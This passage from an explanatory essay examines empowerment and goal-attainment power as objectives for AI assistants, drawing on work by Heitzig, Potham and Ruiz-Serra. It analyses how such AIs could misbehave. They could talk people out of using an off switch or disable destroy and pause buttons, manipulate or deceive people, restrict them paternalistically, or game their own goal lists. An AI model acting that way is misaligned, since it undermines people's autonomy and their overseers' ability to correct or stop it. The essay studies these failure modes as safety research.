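All these systems are weak, so the experiments can't show whether widening people's options would be a good goal for a very capable AI. One bold argument, made online, is that this goal would be almost sufficient. People's values are complicated and will change, so an AI that learned them exactly could still get the distant future wrong. But more health, knowledge, wealth and time make almost any long-term aim easier to achieve. On this view, an AI that maximised people's future empowerment would serve their long-term values, whatever those turned out to be. It would still have to learn their short-term wishes separately, such as a good dinner tonight.

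The main objection is that people want many things for their own sake, such as fun, friendship and relief from suffering, even if these bring them no power. Money is useful because people can eventually spend it, but an AI that valued only people's options would prefer them to keep saving. It might even try to make them want only power, since people who don't care about fun or friendship won't give up options to have them.

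In the hall example, suppose an assistant has the key to the cell where the woman wants to sit because it is quiet. If she goes in, her options fall to 0 bits, but if the assistant locks the cell first, she still has 20 end-states, or about 4.3 bits. An assistant that maximises her options and expects her to choose the cell would therefore lock it, keeping her out of the place she wants to be.

Defenders reply that the AI should maximise people's empowerment only up to a set date, regardless of how they use it afterwards. If the date is 2048, the AI has no reason to oppose people spending their wealth in 2049. They would also add a model of people's short-term wishes and limits on how far the AI may change the people it helps.

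A fixed date removes the AI's reason to stop people from spending their options after that date, but it doesn't stop the AI from changing people before then. An AI could spend Monday earning money for someone and hand it over on Tuesday, or spend Monday making the person hungrier for power, so that they earn more themselves from Tuesday. Both raise the person's empowerment. Defenders reply that a very capable AI would find it easier to earn the money itself. That may be true, but it wouldn't prevent the AI from manipulating the person. The limit on changing people would rule out the manipulation, but to write that limit we would need to say which changes people would accept, and that is a large part of the problem empowerment was supposed to avoid.

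The argument's strength also depends on instrumental convergence holding very widely, for people's goals as well as an AI's. Tarsney's proof that no measure of power always predicts an agent's choice applies to both people and AIs. An AI would often have to choose between different kinds of options for us, such as more wealth or more free time, and empowerment alone wouldn't show which we would want.

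An assistant with this goal would also have reasons to seek power, because with more resources it could do more for people. Early on, it might behave much like an AI that wanted power for its own sake, so we couldn't tell from its behaviour which kind we had built. It would be more open to being shut down than the power-seeking AI, though not entirely. If a person can reach 16 outcomes with the assistant's help and 4 different ones without it, a working off switch makes all 20 available, which is about 4.3 bits of choice. Without the switch, the person has 4 bits, and after pressing it, 2. The assistant should therefore want the person to have a working off switch but never use it. That is better than wanting to take the switch away, but it still gives the assistant a reason to talk people out of pressing it.

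### A fence at the top of the stairs

Du and colleagues hope that empowerment will help avoid assistants that are helpful but constricting. That hope is reasonable for an assistant that removes obstacles and leaves the person to act. But preserving someone's options can also be a reason to restrict that person, which is paternalism if it is done for their own good and without their agreement.

Most people think parents of a small child should put a fence at the top of the stairs, even if the child protests. Suppose the child can get to 16 places in the house without the fence and 8 with it, so the fence reduces the child's options by 1 bit. An assistant that maximizes the child's options over the next ten minutes would take the fence down. One that looks further ahead might find that, without the fence, the child has a one in twenty chance this year of a fall that would reduce their options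 by 1 bit in each of the next 40 years. The average loss from going without the fence for a year is then 2 bit-years, compared with 1 bit-year from having it, so this assistant would put the fence up.

The same calculation applies to a man of 80 who has poor balance and likes to sit in his garden. A fence he can't open would take 1 bit from him for a year. If he has a one in five chance of a fall that would take 1 bit from him in each of the next ten years, the average loss without the fence is 2 bit-years. By this measure, the assistant should fence him in too, although he understands the risk and would rather take it than spend his days upstairs.

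Most of us would treat the two cases differently. The child can't yet weigh a fall against a trip downstairs, and her parents will remove the fence when she can. The man is able to weigh them and has already done so. The calculation gives the same answer for both because it includes what they can reach, but not whether they can judge or what they have decided. Changing the horizon doesn't fix this, because any horizon short enough to lift the restriction on the man would also remove the child's fence.

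The assistant could fit a latch that the man can open and the child can't. The man would keep all his options, and the latch might make him pause before he uses the stairs. A good carer would probably do this. But if the assistant predicts that he will open the latch every morning, his expected loss of options from a fall is almost as large as before, so an assistant that maximises his future options still has a reason to choose a stronger latch.

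Measuring people's options as they see them can reward deception, though it might seem more respectful. If a man in a locked room believes that a lever opens the door, his subjective empowerment rises whether or not the lever is connected to anything. An assistant that maximised this measure could therefore score higher by telling him that the lever works, even if it doesn't. He would stop trusting the assistant once he pulled the lever, but that deters only lies he can check. If the assistant used the true probabilities instead, it would again be overruling the person's view of their options with its own.

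## Would counting attainable goals be better than counting reachable states?

Counting reachable states gives credit for marks on a wall, light switches and error messages because it ignores what an option is good for. One way to fix this is to count instead how many different goals a person could achieve if they tried, and how reliably they could achieve them.

The idea comes from the capability approach, which Amartya Sen pioneered and Martha Nussbaum developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes capabilities as what people are really free to do and be. For example, a woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

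The capability approach has no unit of measurement. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) gives the example of a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line to a nearby city. Each would let different people do new things, so the town needs some way to compare them. Parikh's preliminary model scores a person's situation by the value of the best outcome they could bring about. That score depends on what the person values, which an AI that helps strangers often won't know.

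### One person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that needs only a list of goals a person might have. A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which the room is warm. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. This is the person's capability for that goal. It equals 1 if the current state s already fulfils the goal g, and 0 if everything has ended without fulfilling it. Otherwise

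C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)]

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 and E is the average over possible next states s′. The estimate uses a model of how the person would really behave, including mistakes and habits.

The person's goal-attainment power combines these capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all goals on the list, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of 16 goals with certainty has 4 bits, the same as the empowerment of an agent in the workshop.

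The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all. Each has 1 bit of empowerment. With ζ = 2, the first person has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of goal-attainment power, but the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because no choice makes any outcome more than 50% likely.

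They also differ when people are confused. The two lamp buttons still provide 0.53 bits of empowerment when they give the wrong colour 90% of the time. If the two colours are the only goals, someone who knows about the fault and presses the other button has about 0.7 bits of goal-attainment power, while someone who trusts the labels has −5.6. (Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to fulfil at least one possible goal, which prevents negative values.)

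They derive the formula from seven axioms, the first four of which work together:

| Assumption | What it forces |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal is which. Power rises smoothly with every capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their ranking. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. | A sum over goals, with the same function applied to each capability |
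| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | The function curves upwards |
| Reducing every capability by the same factor, as a delay would, doesn't change how situations rank. | The function is a power, with an exponent above 1 |
| If two parts of life are independent, and each goal combines an aim from both, the person's power in the two parts adds up. | The logarithm |

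The axioms don't determine ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person then has log₂ k bits if they fully control which of k outcomes happens, and −log₂ k bits if chance alone determines it. The formula for capability is less well justified, since their axioms allow a family of formulas and they chose the simplest.

The assumption about moving capability between goals is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a person would have a 60% chance of getting to the library if they tried, and a 40% chance of getting to the pool. With ζ = 2, an assistant could increase this person's power by about 0.4 bits by changing the chances to 80% and 20%. That is bad for the person if they want to swim, and the assistant doesn't know whether they do.

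### Many people, over time

Giving one person a new capability can harm someone else, just as assistants sometimes harm bystanders. In Parikh's example, Sona offers to sell Ravi her car for $600, which would leave her $100 better off and him $300 better off. If Ravi gets a gun, he can take the car for nothing. The gun lets him do more, but Sona loses $500 if he takes the car.

Heitzig and Potham therefore give more weight to people with little power when they combine individuals' scores:

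P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum is over people, and a larger ξ means more aversion to inequality. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the proposal, sets ξ at 1 to protect each person's last yes-or-no choice. If two people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's bit lowers the total, however much power the other gains.

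This protection covers only a trade with one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each. If an AI takes away one person's bit and raises the other two to 3 bits, P goes up from about −0.58 to −0.32. The later paper proves that an AI can't justify taking someone's last bit by empowering k others who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

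The same approach applies to time and uncertainty. Without discounting, and with all aversion settings at 1, a person with 2 bits today and 2 tomorrow counts as better off than one with 1 today and 3 tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham chose this aversion to variation deliberately. Their axioms for time and uncertainty also allow formulas that are indifferent to such variation or favour it.

The AI then *softly* maximises the long-term total, which means it chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which an AI might sacrifice if it maximised the measure as hard as possible.

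### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in a few stylised cases. In one, it decides how many options to put on a menu. The person sometimes picks the wrong item, and longer menus make this more likely. If the person is w times as likely to pick the item they want as any other single item, the best length is about

(w − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With w = 20 and ζ = 2, the AI would offer 19 items, whereas an AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

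Heitzig and Potham say this avoids overwhelming people, but with 19 items the person gets the one they want only 53% of the time. With ten items they would get it 69% of the time, but their goal-attainment power would fall from 2.40 bits to 2.25. A higher ζ would shorten the menu. With ζ = 5, the AI would offer about five items, and the person would get the one they want 83% of the time.

The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeys. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and γ is 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability for either of two goals is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again when the answers differ, capability rises to 0.96, and the chance of carrying out the wrong order falls from 10% to about 1%. Asking a second time isn't worth the delay. This calculation assumes the AI gives no weight to the person's later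 power. In the earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham say a more patient AI would ask more often. When an order can't be undone, delay also keeps the person's choice open longer.

They also prove that it is optimal for the AI to make a binding promise about how it will respond, if it can, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

The case most relevant to safety has a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button gives the person 1 more bit of choice, but pressing pause suspends the AI's help and pressing destroy ends it permanently. Heitzig and Potham find that for most settings the AI would disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. With 100 bits of power for the person when the AI is active and 90 when it isn't, the AI leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

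So the AI accepts correction only if the chance of being paused is low enough. In Heitzig and Potham's approximation for people who already have a lot of power, the limit is about 1 divided by the number of bits that the AI's help is worth. If its help were worth 100 bits, it would disable the pause button if it thought the chance of a pause was above about 1%. The more that people depend on such an AI, the less likely it is to let them stop it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down or turn against people, which should discourage it from making them dependent.

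They make other predictions without formal analysis. The AI would tend to follow social norms, divide resources fairly evenly and avoid giving people the means to harm others. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. And it might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make cooperation harder.

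### From attaining goals to having influence

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove how this measure is related to empowerment. The link is goal revelation, which is how much somebody could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The result is a chain of four quantities, all in bits:

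floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to events ≤ empowerment

If people usually get what they want, an observer can usually tell what they wanted from what they got, so frequent goal attainment guarantees a minimum amount of revelation. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and attains it 90% of the time. An observer who sees the result can guess the goal correctly at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem that limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are usually right, then implies at least 0.53 bits of revelation. This reasoning requires that no course of events fulfils two goals at once.

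Revelation can't exceed the information that flows from the person's actions to events, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. That flow can't exceed empowerment, which is its maximum over all possible ways of acting.

The guarantees don't hold in reverse. A person can have plenty of empowerment without revealing any goal, or reveal a goal without ever attaining it.

### Seven useless switches

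Ruiz-Serra and colleagues demonstrate the problem with empowerment using a person who wants to get into one of four rooms. A robot can either make the rooms accessible or activate a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the person's goals. The person has three steps:

| | Switches work | Rooms are accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at each step | Flip one of 7 switches, or wait | Enter one of 4 rooms and stay there, or wait |
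| Possible courses of events | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 4 rooms × 3 possible entry times + 1 for never entering = 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore activate the switches and keep the person out of every room. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

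Empowerment here covers the whole course of events, but counting only the final states would lead to the same choice. The person could leave the board in 64 arrangements (6 bits), but could end up in only five places if the rooms were accessible (about 2.3 bits). Goal-attainment power ranks the two options correctly, since the person can attain four goals with accessible rooms and none with the board.

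### An interface that delivers the wrong thing

Maximising goal revelation, which is 2 bits for the rooms and 0 for the switches, isn't enough. For example, suppose a drinks machine has a tea button and a coffee button, and delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. If customers are equally likely to want either drink, goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose somebody swaps the wires. Customers who want tea press the tea button and get coffee 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what each customer wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But customers never get the drink they want.

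Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this happens with any such relabelling. No function of goal revelation can guarantee that people attain their goals, because revelation is the same before and after the swap. An assistant that maximised revelation would have no reason to repair the machine.

The proof assumes that customers keep pressing the same buttons. With a drinks machine, most would notice the mistake and press the other button. They might not notice in a more complicated system, where they can't easily tell which of their actions led to a bad result.

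### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both examples to make the measures disagree, so they also tested 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could choose from eight actions, and each action had five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal.

The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor from goal attainment in 41.8%. Picking at random from 50 states would give a match 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. When the top states differed, the gap was often small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

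The measures were also more likely to agree in these environments because every outcome was something the person might want, so there were no useless switches, and because nobody had scrambled the results. The measures agree less in larger environments, so the error could be large for an AI that makes many choices in a complicated world.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a version of the floor that developers could calculate from records of an AI system in use. Suppose there are four possible goals, people attain the one they are pursuing 90% of the time, and a goal picked at random would be fulfilled 25% of the time. Goal revelation is then at least 1.37 bits. A fall in this number could be a sign that people were losing power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on it, because a measurement becomes unreliable when the system being measured is rewarded for it.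 Calculating the floor also requires a record of what each person was trying to do. Developers who have that record should watch the success rate too, because a system that reliably thwarted people would also reveal something about their goals.

### Who writes the list of goals?

Counting goals solves the problem of useless switches only if the list of goals leaves out "switch 3 is on". Someone has to decide which goals to list, and, as with states, the count depends on how finely they describe them. Suppose a person can attain five of the ten goals on a list. If somebody divides each of those five into four variants, the person's measured power goes up by 2 bits, although nothing in their life has changed.

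Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure and consider automatically making every possible state a goal. In their version for general use, each possible course of events counts as a goal. Nobody then has to list the goals, but the seven switches become valuable again, because every sequence of flips is a goal the person can attain.

Philosophers have had the same difficulty with capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bernard Williams's example of being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, a capability that hardly matters unless one brand turns out to affect people's health. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that a capability theory of justice needs a metric, which specifies the valuable capabilities, and a rule for distributing them. Heitzig and Potham's formula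 for combining people's power is a detailed rule, but their metric depends on the list.

Nussbaum does provide a list, which she derives from the requirements of human dignity. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum doesn't pay enough attention to unequal power relations. Such relations would matter here too, because whoever writes an AI's list decides which of other people's goals the AI will protect.

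The count could also give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could start out ignorant of people's goals and learn these weights over time. This would help with the washing liquid and the switches, but the AI would then have to work out what people want.

### Could the AI cheat?

An AI that can influence its own list of goals might add goals that people can already attain, or split them into many variants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising this kind of objective can exploit the choice of goals, and they study the problem and a possible fix in a companion manuscript. Preventing the AI from editing the list would rule out the most direct way of doing this. But if somebody else compiled the list from what people say they want, the AI could still influence it by encouraging people to talk about easy goals.

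The AI can also score well by overestimating people, because capability is the chance that the *modelled* person would attain a goal. Suppose it believes that someone is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other, when the true figure is 7. It will offer them 19 items, and they will choose correctly only 28% of the time. With the right model, it would offer six, and they would choose correctly 58% of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn that training the AI's world model could lead to this kind of "wishful thinking", and call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

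There has been very little testing so far. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that a program can learn from the measure in a simple world. But the grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test the formula for weighing people's interests against each other. Every open square also counted as a goal, so there were no useless options to exclude.

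In a much less controlled experiment, Heitzig gave a bot running on Claude Opus 4.6 the purpose of increasing human power and explicitly told it not to maximise that power. The bot reasoned well about this purpose in hundreds of posts on a social network for bots, but it often told people that it was trying to maximise human empowerment. Heitzig isn't convinced that the bot acts on its stated purpose, and would prefer a system in which programmers write the decision rule and the AI learns only its model of the world and how to evaluate actions.
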